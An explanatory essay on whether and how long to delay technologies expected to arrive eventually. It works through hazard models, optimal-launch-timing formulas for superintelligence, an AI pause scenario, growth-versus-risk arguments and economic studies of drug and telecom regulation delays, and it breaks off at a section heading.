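# The value of delaying a technology that will eventually be built anyway

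## What it means to delay something that will be built anyway

Delaying a technology means making it arrive, or come into wide use, later than it would have without restraint. This is a smaller aim than prevention. Governments and scientists have tried to delay nuclear weapons, some genetics experiments, new drugs and, more recently, the most capable AI systems. The people who asked for delay often accepted that someone would eventually succeed. If a technology will exist by the 2040s whatever anyone does, the case for delay has to explain why it would be better for it to arrive in 2040 than in 2032.

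Delaying a technology from 2032 to 2040 postpones both its harms and its benefits by eight years, which is a gain in itself only if the harms are larger. More importantly, the delay may change the chance that things go badly once the technology is built. Most of the case for delay, and much of the case against it, rests on that possibility.

### What "eventually" leaves open

The best-known statement of the idea that technologies eventually arrive is the Technological Completion Conjecture in Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that as long as scientific and technical work does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Even if a project is stopped and everyone neglects that line of research, instruments and general understanding keep improving until the neglected step takes very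 little effort or someone reaches the same capability another way. Bostrom grants that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult ever to reach, or people might simply never develop it even though science continued.

The conjecture concerns the long run and gives no dates, so even someone who fully accepts it learns very little from it about any given decade. Bostrom thinks one can consider technology central to history and still believe that, in a re-run, the Industrial Revolution would have happened at another time and place, or that a slow trickle of invention would have replaced it. He writes that the results of having all these capabilities may depend on the order in which they come, the social, legal and cultural setting, the choices of individuals and institutions, and luck. Having a capability also doesn't mean that anyone will use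 it.

A person who is certain that some device will exist by the 2040s still does not know when it will arrive, what else will exist by then, who will build it, under which rules, or how well prepared everyone will be. Delay can change what else exists by then. A commenter in an online discussion titled *why slow progress is more dangerous than fast progress* suggests that we might want to wait for seat belts and traffic lights before using cars widely. The same cars would then cause fewer deaths. Similarly, Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, wants vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come quickly and biological weapons to come as late as possible.

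The order in which technologies arrive can also be a reason for haste. In the same paper, Bostrom argued for getting superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in practically every field) early. He thought that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it first would shorten the dangerous gap between the invention of self-copying nanomachines and the building of defences against them, whereas having nanomachines first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

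Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In reply to the objection that cutting research funding is futile because someone else will do the work, he wrote that it also matters when a technology is developed, "by whom, and in what context". He added that people almost never raise this objection to proposals to increase funding, although it would apply equally well there. *Differential technological development*, an online introduction to the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, reprints these passages at length.

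The same introduction includes a remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that suggests a limit on what delay can achieve. He imagined the world of 1800 being magically replaced by the world of 1900. People in the nineteenth century would have lived much better lives, but in the long run the same things would have happened, a hundred years sooner. Christiano was discussing faster progress, but the same reasoning applies to delay. A restraint that slowed everything equally, including the dangerous technology, safety research, laws and defences, would mostly postpone the same events. Delay changes the odds only if some useful work, such as safety research, continues in the meantime.

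### Forms of delay

A technology's "arrival" can mean the date it is first technically ready to deploy or the date it is released at scale. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, separates the time until a system is ready from any deliberate pause before its release. Some forms of delay postpone readiness, while others postpone only the release.

A research moratorium stops the work. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain gene-splicing experiments until scientists had met to discuss the hazards. A hold on deployment lets the work finish but keeps the product from its users. For example, an American drug company with a working medicine may not sell it until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The supplement *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about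 AI, cites drug licensing as one sign that societies slow technologies down all the time. It also complains that the agency seems to kill far more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by keeping out bad ones.

Staged release means releasing a technology in parts. The AI company OpenAI, for example, published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest. Denial of materials withholds what a builder needs, as when supplier countries refuse to sell uranium-enrichment equipment to a government they suspect of wanting a bomb. Sabotage breaks what the builder already has. The standard modern example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz.

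A limit on pace lets work continue, but no faster than a rule permits. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that outside assessors hold each leading AI company to a maximum risk of existential catastrophe, for example 1 percent a month. The economist Li Gan models such rules in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In the model, a company that reaches the ceiling slows down just enough to stay at it and moves the freed computing power into safety research.

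Two delays of the same length can have different benefits. Gan compares two pauses on research into stronger AI. In one, the company uses all its chips to serve customers. In the other, customers keep the share they had, and the chips freed by the pause go to safety research. Both pauses could start and end on the same dates, but after the first, nobody would know more about safety.

### Announced length and net delay

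Moratoria and limits on pace are usually meant for everyone in a field, while sabotage and denial of materials fall on one actor. Whether delaying one actor is worthwhile depends on whether the danger comes from that actor having the technology or from the technology existing at all. Nuclear weapons had existed for some 65 years by the time of Stuxnet, so it could only delay one more government's ability to make them, which was what people who feared that government in particular wanted. In the second case, delaying a single developer helps only until the next one arrives, and may even do harm. The forum post *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* lists several arguments against postponement, including that a delay binding only the most safety-minded developers could hurt safety, since the others would carry on.

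For this reason the announced length of a delay can be a poor guide to its effect. Net delay is how long a restraint postpones the danger itself, after subtracting the progress others make in the meantime and any catching up afterwards. The AI Futures Project, cited by Gan, puts the leading country's lead in AI at four to eight months, and estimates that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's most advanced work halted. On these figures, if the leader halts for two years and the rival does not join, the rival draws level after about one year and the frontier begins to move again, so the rest of the halt delays hardly anyone but the leader.

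These numbers are a forecasting group's judgement, and Gan's paper models the rival as a fixed limit on how long the leader may wait, so the rival cannot respond by speeding up. But the same structure applies more generally. Even a pause that everyone observes can delay a technology by less than the pause's full length. If all developers stop for twelve months, then restart with better tools and make up four of those months, the net delay is eight months. In principle the net delay could be zero, and Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

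### Hazard, state hazard and step hazard

Judging whether eight months of net delay make anyone safer requires a measure of risk over time. One such measure is the hazard, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If a boiler has a 1 percent chance of exploding each month, as long as it hasn't exploded yet, its chance of exploding within a year is about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because the boiler can explode only once.

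The boiler poses a state risk, one that builds up for as long as the world or the household stays in a given condition. Natural dangers are typically of this kind. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* notes that unless somebody learns to deflect asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Because the risk grows with time spent in the condition, there is always a reason to leave it soon.

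Step hazard, which many writers call transition risk, is the risk of moving to a more powerful technology, regardless of how quickly the move is made. Bostrom gives the example of a patient with severe heart disease who has a small chance of dying each day, and who could have bypass surgery, with a much larger chance of dying during the operation. The disease is a state hazard because its risk adds up over time, while the surgery is a step hazard. Delaying the operation for a month exposes the patient to another month of risk from the disease, and makes the surgery safer only if a better surgeon or method becomes available in that time.

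The EA Forum entry correctly concludes that step risks create no presumption for or against postponing. But a single undertaking can also carry risks that grow with time, and then slowing down increases the total danger. Gan compares AI development to a mountain expedition, with one danger for each day spent high up and another for each stretch climbed. A party that climbs at half speed faces the same stretches and spends more nights on the mountain. If it stops, it avoids the danger of climbing while it rests, but not the danger of being at altitude.

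The effect of a delay therefore depends on when it happens. Holding a technology back before it exists prolongs exposure to existing hazards, such as disease, asteroids, and other technologies already in use. Stopping when a fairly dangerous version is already in wide use prolongs exposure to the hazard of that version. For AI, how long to wait depends heavily on how the hazards of waiting compare with the hazard of the step itself. According to *Superintelligence 27*, the notes of an online reading group on his 2014 book, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk of AI. Someone who thinks other dangers are large or growing would favor a shorter wait by the same reasoning.

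### Five uses of the time

There are five main ways the operation could become safer in the meantime, and they require different things from the people who are waiting.

Safety research changes the technology itself so that it is less likely to fail or to do something nobody intended. It needs researchers, money and often access to something close to the finished technology, as well as a problem that research can solve. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) replies to Bostrom's suggestion that the danger of an unfriendly superintelligence is a reason to delay or rethink progress in AI. Agar accepts that AI poses problems nobody can solve at present, but insists on separating those we can reasonably expect to solve from those we cannot. Extra years of research therefore add little if a solution would arrive in time anyway, and nothing if no solution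 is coming. Delay is useful when the research is succeeding but would otherwise finish too late.

Regulation is a different kind of preparation. A legislature can write a licensing law, and an agency can hire inspectors, without anyone improving the technology. For a delay to help them, they must learn enough about the technology during it to regulate sensibly, and that may be hard while the technology is still being designed.

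Defences protect people from a technology without changing the technology itself. Examples are a vaccine against a pathogen that someone might release and a repair to software that someone might attack. The useful period for preparing a defence starts when defenders learn what is coming and ends when attackers can get hold of it. A delay helps in this way only if someone uses the time to make or distribute the defence.

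Delay gives others more time to detect and respond to a project. If a government that decided to build a bomb would need a year instead of a month, other governments would have eleven more months to notice and act. The extra time helps even if no one makes a discovery during it, provided someone is watching and able to respond.

Verification, which means checking that others are keeping to a limit they have accepted, affects both how long a delay lasts and what it can be used for. A developer who cannot tell whether a rival has stopped has good reason not to stop either, or to start again early. A delay can also provide time to set up inspectors, measuring instruments and agreed procedures. With these in place, a restraint that began with one cautious actor has a better chance of binding the rest.

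## How extra time changes the total risk

A delay gives people time for research, rules or defences, but existing dangers continue in the meantime. The delay lowers the total risk only if it reduces later danger by more than it adds while people wait. This comparison is easier to make with hazards than with probabilities, because hazards can be added together.

### From hazards to a probability

Take a hazard of 1 percent a month that lasts two years. The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly hazards: 24 × 0.01 = 0.24. As with the boiler, the probability of a catastrophe is a little lower than the sum. Multiplying the chances of surviving each short stretch of time gives e^(−H) as the chance of surviving all of them. The probability of catastrophe is therefore

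P = 1 − e^(−H)

If the monthly hazards add up to H, the total risk is 1 − e^(−H), so H = 0.24 gives a risk of 21 percent. The formula also works if the hazard changes from month to month. A one-off event that causes a catastrophe with probability r adds −ln(1 − r) to H, so a 20 percent risk adds about 0.22.

When the total hazard H is small, the probability P is almost equal to it. When H is large, P is well below it, and cutting the hazards by some fraction lowers P by a smaller fraction. If safety work halves every hazard, a 10 percent risk falls to about 5 percent, but a 75 percent risk falls only to 50 percent.

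### Slowing the same progress

Suppose developers take a technology through a series of improvements over 24 months. The versions already in use carry a state hazard of 0.01 a month, and the improvements carry step hazards that sum to 0.30. The cumulative hazard is 0.24 + 0.30 = 0.54, which gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe. Now suppose a rule stretches the same improvements over 36 months, and nobody does anything useful with the extra year. The step hazards still sum to 0.30, but the state hazard now adds up to 0.36, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 48 percent.

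Gan writes the general rule as a sum over levels of capability instead of dates, using the distinction between state and step hazard from Bostrom's 2014 book. The state hazard is the monthly risk of having a technology at a given level, and it is multiplied by the number of months spent at that level. The step hazard is the risk of each move up to the next level, and it is added to the total. Speed affects only the number of months.

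The slower path is safer only if preparation during the extra year reduces the hazards. In the example, an 18 percent reduction just brings the total back to 0.54. A reduction of one third lowers the total to 0.44 and the chance of catastrophe to 36 percent.

### How long to wait

A very simple model gives the best length for a delay. Bostrom credits it to Damon Binder, who published it in 2021 to work out when to deploy a superintelligent system. The same reasoning applies to any technology that is dangerous to introduce but would remove other dangers once it worked.

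Suppose the technology is ready and its builders can launch it now or T years from now. A launch at time T causes a catastrophe with probability r0·e^(−aT), where r0 is the launch risk today and a is the yearly rate at which preparation reduces it. Until the launch, the world also runs a background hazard of m a year from everything else, and a successful launch ends that hazard. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

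S(T) = e^(−mT) × (1 − r0·e^(−aT))

Write r for the launch risk at time T. Waiting a little longer reduces the launch risk at a rate of a × r a year. It also exposes the world to the background hazard, at a cost of m × (1 − r) a year. The factor 1 − r appears because a background catastrophe makes a difference only where the launch would have gone well. Waiting is worthwhile for as long as the gain exceeds the cost, and the two are equal when

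r = m / (a + m)

The builders should launch when the risk has fallen to this level, or at once if it is already lower. Setting r equal to r0·e^(−aT) gives the best wait:

T = (1/a) × ln[r0 × (a + m) / m]

In this example, the launch risk is 20 percent today and a = 0.2, so each year of preparation removes about 18 percent of the remaining launch risk. Launching immediately gives an 80 percent chance of survival. The best wait depends on the background hazard as follows.

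| Background hazard (m) | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Chance of surviving wait and launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 18.5 years | 0.5% | 97.7% |
| 1% a year | 7.2 years | 4.8% | 88.6% |
| 2.5% a year | 2.9 years | 11.1% | 82.6% |

In the middle row, the first year of waiting cuts the launch risk from 20 to 16.4 percent and adds less than one percentage point of background risk. The eighth year cuts the launch risk only from 4.9 to 4.0 percent and adds slightly more background risk than it removes. Waiting too long can be worse than not waiting at all. If the background risk were really 2.5 percent a year and the builders waited 18.5 years because they believed it was 0.1 percent, the chance of survival would be 63 percent.

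Much therefore depends on what m measures. The 2.5 percent figure is one divided by 40, the number of years Bostrom assumes the average living person has left. It is a person's yearly chance of dying from any cause, not humanity's chance of destruction. How to weigh such deaths against the loss of everyone is a separate question.

If only humanity's survival counts, natural dangers barely matter. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. If that were the only background risk, the best wait in the example would be at least 52 years. Someone who recommends a short wait for humanity's sake must therefore believe that other human-made dangers are considerable and that the new technology would remove them.

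The same calculation gives different results for different actors. A government that sees a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, and expects the technology to protect it, would accept a launch risk of 4.8 percent. If humanity as a whole faced only a 0.1 percent annual risk, it would do better to wait until the launch risk fell to 0.5 percent.

Slower preparation calls for a longer wait, but only up to a point. With a background hazard of 1 percent and the same starting risk, the best wait is under two years if preparation is fast (a = 2) and nearly eight if it is slower (a = 0.1). If a is 0.04 or less, the best choice is to launch at once, since preparation is then too slow to make up for the danger of waiting. Bostrom finds a similar pattern in his model, which counts years of life, with one exception. If the starting risk is extremely high and safety work achieves next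 to nothing, the best choice is never to launch, because people without the technology still live out their remaining years.

The simple model's result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a successful launch ends the background hazard. If some of that hazard would remain, only the part that the launch removes counts against waiting. Giving one more government a bomb, for example, may not protect the rest of the world from anything, and then this reason against waiting disappears. The second assumption is that the launch risk keeps falling at the same proportional rate while the builders wait. If researchers ran out of things they could learn without launching, further waiting would prolong exposure to the background hazard without reducing the launch risk.

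### A twelve-month pause in Gan's scenario

A single launch date describes AI development poorly, because companies build stronger systems in stages and each stage may be dangerous while it is in use. Gan makes the same comparison for staged development, using a scenario that runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control, or a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

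If the developer instead pauses for 12 months at the start, its computing power stays constant and safety research keeps its usual 5 percent share. Each month of research removes 8.3 percent of the remaining later hazard. After a year about 36 percent is left, a drop from 1.386 to 0.493. The existing AI adds 0.018 during the pause, for a total of 0.511, or a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

The year of waiting adds so little risk because the first system in the scenario is much less dangerous than its successors. Its state hazard is about 0.0024 a month, while the full-speed hazard reaches 1.2 a month by the end of the period. By Gan's test, a short pause helps if the share of later hazard that a month of research removes, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, exceeds the hazard of standing still for that month. Gan identifies this as the condition in Binder's and Bostrom's models, applied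 to a path instead of a single launch. At the start of the scenario, research would need to remove only about 0.17 percent of later hazard a month for a pause to be worthwhile. Pausing becomes less favorable as more dangerous systems come into use.

The fall from 75 to 40 percent is an input to this calculation. Both numbers come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which gives them "for the sake of example." The group says it is highly uncertain about how fast such a transition would go and how hard it is to make AI safe. The 40 percent was its guess about a different policy, its proposed limit on each company's monthly risk, with the United States staying ahead of China. Gan represented that policy as a 12-month pause, then solved for the monthly yield that would produce 40 percent and got 8.3 percent. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month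 of safety research lowers the hazard.

Still, anyone who accepts the two probabilities must also think that each month of research at a very modest share of computing power removes about a twelfth of all later danger. If each month removes only half as much, the same pause leaves a risk of 57 percent. The starting risk is also disputable. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent for outcomes of this kind. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent, a pause that cut the cumulative hazard in the same proportion would leave a little under 4 percent. That would still be a large relative improvement, but it would lower the risk by about six percentage points instead of 35.

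### The same pause when research yields nothing

If safety research produces nothing, the 12-month pause adds a year of exposure to the first system without reducing the later hazards. With computing power held constant, this adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 75.7 percent. The increase is small, again because the pause comes early.

Gan gets a different result if computing power keeps growing during the pause. In this scenario it doubles every six months, so the developer restarts with four times as much as before. The developer then passes through the later levels faster than it would have without a pause, and the period ends only about five months late. Spending less time at dangerous levels removes 0.201 of cumulative hazard, while the pause adds 0.028. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, even without any progress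 on safety.

It would be unwise to rely on this benefit, because Gan assumes that each step is equally dangerous whether developers take it quickly or slowly. If rushed steps are more dangerous, for example because there is less time to test each system before building the next, catching up could cancel or reverse the gain. The AI Futures Project similarly warns that if an international agreement broke down, computing power that a country had kept away from AI development could cause a very fast transition.

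A steady slowdown does not have this accidental benefit. Gan also considers a rule that cuts the share of computing power for building stronger AI from 50 to 7.7 percent, which stretches the 18 months to 30. The developer then spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones. If safety research yields nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, to about 80 percent. With the yield of 8.3 percent a month, the same rule lowers it by nearly 59 points, partly because it also gives safety research a quarter of the computing power. So in Gan's analysis, whether a year's slowdown is very good or somewhat bad depends on the yield of safety research, which nobody knows.

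### The argument for moving faster

If slowing down prolongs exposure to state hazards, speeding up should shorten it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner base their case for faster growth on this point. In their first model, the hazard at any time depends only on the world's level of technology. The hazard traces a curve over time, and the area under it is the cumulative hazard. Faster development compresses the curve horizontally. It may raise the hazard next year, because a more dangerous level arrives sooner, but the world spends less time at each level, so the cumulative hazard falls.

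Suppose the world has to pass through a period in which the risk of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year. If the period lasts 20 years, the total risk is 18 percent. If growth is twice as fast and the period lasts 10 years, the total is under 10 percent. By the same reasoning, stopping for good is the worst choice, because a world that stays forever at a level of technology with any positive annual risk will eventually have a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The annual risk may well have been lower then, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

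This depends on there being a safer period to reach. If the hazard never falls toward zero, the area under its curve is infinite and a catastrophe is certain at any speed, so acceleration does neither harm nor good. The paper's second model offers a reason for the hazard to fall: richer people will pay more for safety, because as consumption rises, they value additional consumption less and survival more. In the model, policy can lower the hazard by holding consumption below the maximum that technology allows. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology, x is the fraction of possible consumption that policy permits, and β is larger than α. If α is 1 and β is 2, a society that doubles its technology and keeps its consumption unchanged has to halve x, and its hazard falls by half. Under a sensible policy, the hazard can rise at first and later decline, and faster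 growth makes the decline come sooner.

The assumption of sensible policy is the weak point. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2020), a commenter passes on Carl Shulman's main objection to an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner, that it treats policy on such risks as a single choice by the whole world, made by weighing consumption against danger. Rival governments or companies might spend too little on safety however rich they became, since each would pay for its own caution but share the benefit with everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration could be dangerous if policy failures are extreme enough or if speed adds to the risk directly. For steps whose danger does not depend on speed, they agree that acceleration does not change the total risk, as in Gan's sum.

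In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the rate of growth that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Up to that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk. Beyond it, faster growth still raises consumption but also raises the risk, so even on their account development can be too fast.

Their argument is strongest against slowing all technology at once. They note that it covers only a perfectly balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. As an example of an unbalanced acceleration, they set the hazard to A × x, where A grows as (1 + t)^k and x, which now stands for safety policies and tools that improve with calendar time, falls as 1/(1 + t)². The cumulative hazard is 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1 and infinite if k is above 1, so a large enough acceleration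 makes a catastrophe certain.

Slowing A lowers the risk in the same example. If k falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the cumulative hazard falls from 2 to 1.33 and the chance of survival nearly doubles, from 14 to 26 percent. The benefit comes entirely from x continuing to improve while A is held back. Delaying one dangerous technology resembles this case more than it resembles a general slowdown, provided that the technology is not itself a main source of the safety improvements. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that favouring vaccines over the tools for engineering pathogens, much as Bostrom recommended, may well do more against pandemics than changing the speed of all research.

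## What a year of delay costs, and how to weigh it

People who wait for a safer technology may lose money, years of life or, in the extreme case, some chance that humanity survives. Economists have estimated the losses of money and years of life for drugs, telephones and a genetically modified crop. Weighing the chance of survival depends on whether we count only people alive today or also those who might live later, which measurement cannot settle.

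### Costs that economists have measured

In 1962 the United States Congress required the Food and Drug Administration to approve all claims for a new drug, including the claim that it worked, before the drug went on sale. Congress wanted to stop people from spending money on drugs that did not do what their makers promised. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs a year with a new chemical ingredient in the twelve years to 1962, and an average of 16 a year in the next eight years.

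Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated whether the protection was worth the lost drugs. He used consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would pay for something and what they actually pay. If a patient would pay $50 for an effective medicine that costs $20, she loses $30 of surplus each time she would have bought it and cannot. If the medicine is useless, keeping it off the market saves her $20. Peltzman also used experts' evaluations of drugs. He found that people lost far more in benefits from effective drugs than they saved by not buying ineffective ones, a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

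The calculation assumes that buyers can judge what a medicine is worth to them. The magazine Reason, which admired Peltzman's work, predicted that the FDA would defend itself by rejecting that assumption. The objection has some force, since patients often recover without help and cannot tell whether the pill did anything. Drug discovery might also have slowed without the law. Separating the law's effect from other causes requires a comparison, for example with Britain, where the 1962 law did not apply. The political scientist David Seidman wrote that policymakers gave studies of this kind an "exceedingly chilly reception." He thought the risks and benefits were hard to weigh because nobody knows either precisely and people may disagree about how to value them.

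Congress later moved in the other direction with the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts, under which drug companies pay fees and the FDA reviews their applications faster. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) used these laws to study the trade-off between speed and safety. An earlier version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), converted the economic gain from earlier access into years of life. It estimated that faster review saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years and lost at most about 56,000. The upper limit on harm assumes that faster review caused every later withdrawal of a drug for safety reasons, and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. The limit is less extreme than it sounds, because it leaves out any harm from drugs that stayed on sale.

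Philipson and Sun estimate that faster review produced a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion, at a safety cost of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Faster review was barely worthwhile if the smallest gain and the largest cost are correct, and clearly worthwhile otherwise.

The cost of a month's delay also varies greatly between products. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, because it changed the course of the economy as well as improving health. A month's delay to another drug for a condition that is already treatable would cost far less.

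Jerry Hausman's *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997) estimates the consumer surplus lost while American regulators held back voice messaging and mobile telephony for years. Hausman estimated how demand for each service responded to its price, extended the demand curve up to the price at which nobody would buy, and treated the delay as if that price had applied. He put the loss at a little over $1 billion a year for voice messaging and tens of billions a year for mobile telephones. These figures depend on the assumed shape of the curve, since nobody observes sales at such high prices.

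Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice that supplies vitamin A, which many poor children lack. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates that the delay in approving it lost India 1.4 million life-years over a decade. It also estimates that, for the Indian government's inaction to make sense, the costs of approval must have seemed to be about $199 million a year. Critics reply that much of the delay was not due to restraint, because breeders were still trying to make the rice yield as well as ordinary varieties, and farmers could not have grown it even with approval.

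These studies compare an earlier benefit with a limited harm. A bad drug may injure thousands of people, but regulators can withdraw it. None of the studies estimates the harm from an accident that kills everyone.

### Counting everyone who might ever live

A standard utilitarian adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live and gives people in the distant future the same weight as people today. In 2003 Bostrom estimated the loss from delay on this view, supposing that people will eventually settle other star systems. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars, and he assumed that an average star could support 10 billion people. On these assumptions, more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay.

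Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for a billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of the total value, while extinction would lose all of it. Reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of over 10 million years.

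On this view, the length of a delay hardly matters compared with whether the delay raises or lowers the risk. Deaths from old age during the wait count for almost nothing, but a small yearly chance of nuclear war that ends civilization still counts fully, so the argument does not support waiting in itself.

The figure of 10 million years also depends on treating all years alike. If someone discounts the future by 1 percent a year, a steady stream of benefits lasting forever is worth only 100 times its first year, and postponing it by a year loses 1 percent of its value. Reducing the risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of about one year.

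Another objection applies only to AI. If an asteroid destroyed humanity, nothing would be left to settle the galaxies, but AI systems that displaced humanity might do it. Whether the loss would still be total depends on whether those systems would be conscious and pursue anything worthwhile. Some utilitarians argue that preferring human descendants is favoritism toward one species. Others answer that AI systems would probably not care about the things that make a future good.

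### Counting only people alive now

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure disease and aging, delaying it by a year would mean failing to prevent most of those 62 million deaths.

Bostrom first compares launching at once with never launching. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, he supposes, everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

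(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x can be as high as 97 percent. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6 percent.

The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would fall to 33 percent. Unlike the drug studies, this calculation starts from an assumed benefit, and nobody has evidence about how much an unbuilt technology would lengthen lives.

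The more useful question is when to launch. Bostrom uses the trade-off between background hazard and launch risk from Binder's model, but counts expected years of life. The table gives some of his results, with columns for the risk of launching today and rows for the share of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes.

| Yearly safety progress | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
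|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 58.1 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

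As in Binder's model, very fast and very slow progress both favor an early launch. In the column that starts at 50 percent, if safety work removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, people die of other causes faster than the launch gets safer. Bostrom's formula then favors launching immediately, as it does at any risk below 69 percent. At 10 percent a year, it favors waiting until the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, which takes 9.4 years. At 90 percent a year, it favors waiting until the risk is 1 percent, but that takes less than two years.

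The risk remaining at the formula's best launch date can be very high. If the starting risk is 50 percent and progress is 5 percent a year, that date comes when the chance of killing everyone is still about 32 percent.

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year also makes these waits too short. The people who lose from a short wait are those who die during it, so the relevant rate is the current one. That rate is 62 million deaths a year, or under 0.8 percent of the roughly 8 billion people alive, since most people alive today will die decades from now. With 0.8 percent in the formula and progress of 10 percent a year, launching becomes worthwhile when the risk falls to about 6 percent instead of 19. Allowing for the death rate to rise as today's population ages, someone who starts at 20 percent should then wait roughly nine to eleven years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's table.

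### Discounting, caution, age and poverty

Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. The first is a discount rate of 3 percent a year, so a year of life counts for less the further away it is. The second is that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. The third is risk aversion. He notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, even though it leaves their expected years unchanged. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

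| Assumptions | 20% risk, 10% yearly progress | 50% risk, 1% yearly progress | 50% risk, 10% yearly progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected years of life only | 8.1 months | Launch now | 9.4 years |
| Discount rate of 3% | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the waits because it reduces the present value of the long life that a launch could bring. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18, so the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97 to 44 percent. If life after the launch is much better than life now, discounting can shorten the waits instead, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

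Bostrom concludes that none of these changes overturns his main result. This holds for the last column, where the waits stay between about seven and eleven years, but it holds less well when safety progress is slow. In the middle column, a discount rate that economists regard as ordinary moves the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. Even with risk aversion, someone who starts at a 50 percent risk with safety progress of 10 percent a year launches when the risk is about 21 percent.

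Different people should also prefer different dates. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula implies that a very ill person with a 10 percent chance of dying this year should accept any launch risk below about 48 percent, while a healthy person with a 0.2 percent chance should wait until the risk falls to about 1 percent. A healthy young majority and a dying minority therefore have conflicting interests, even if they agree on the facts.

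Bostrom argues that poor people also have reason to prefer an earlier date, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Poor countries have younger populations than rich ones, but their average remaining life expectancy is still lower. If a government gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off, as prioritarian philosophers recommend, the best date moves earlier.

One view of fairness instead favors a significantly longer wait. Some people think that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that living much longer adds little. On this view, an early launch could deprive the young of the normal span that the old have already had. Bostrom rejects the view, arguing in part that the years after 70 seem less valuable mainly because of illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a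 remaining year of life for excellent health.

Progress in ordinary medicine would lower everyone's risk of dying during a delay. If deaths from aging were going to fall by 90 percent within five years without advanced AI, a 50-year delay would expose people to less risk of death than a ten-year delay does now.

### Growth against extinction

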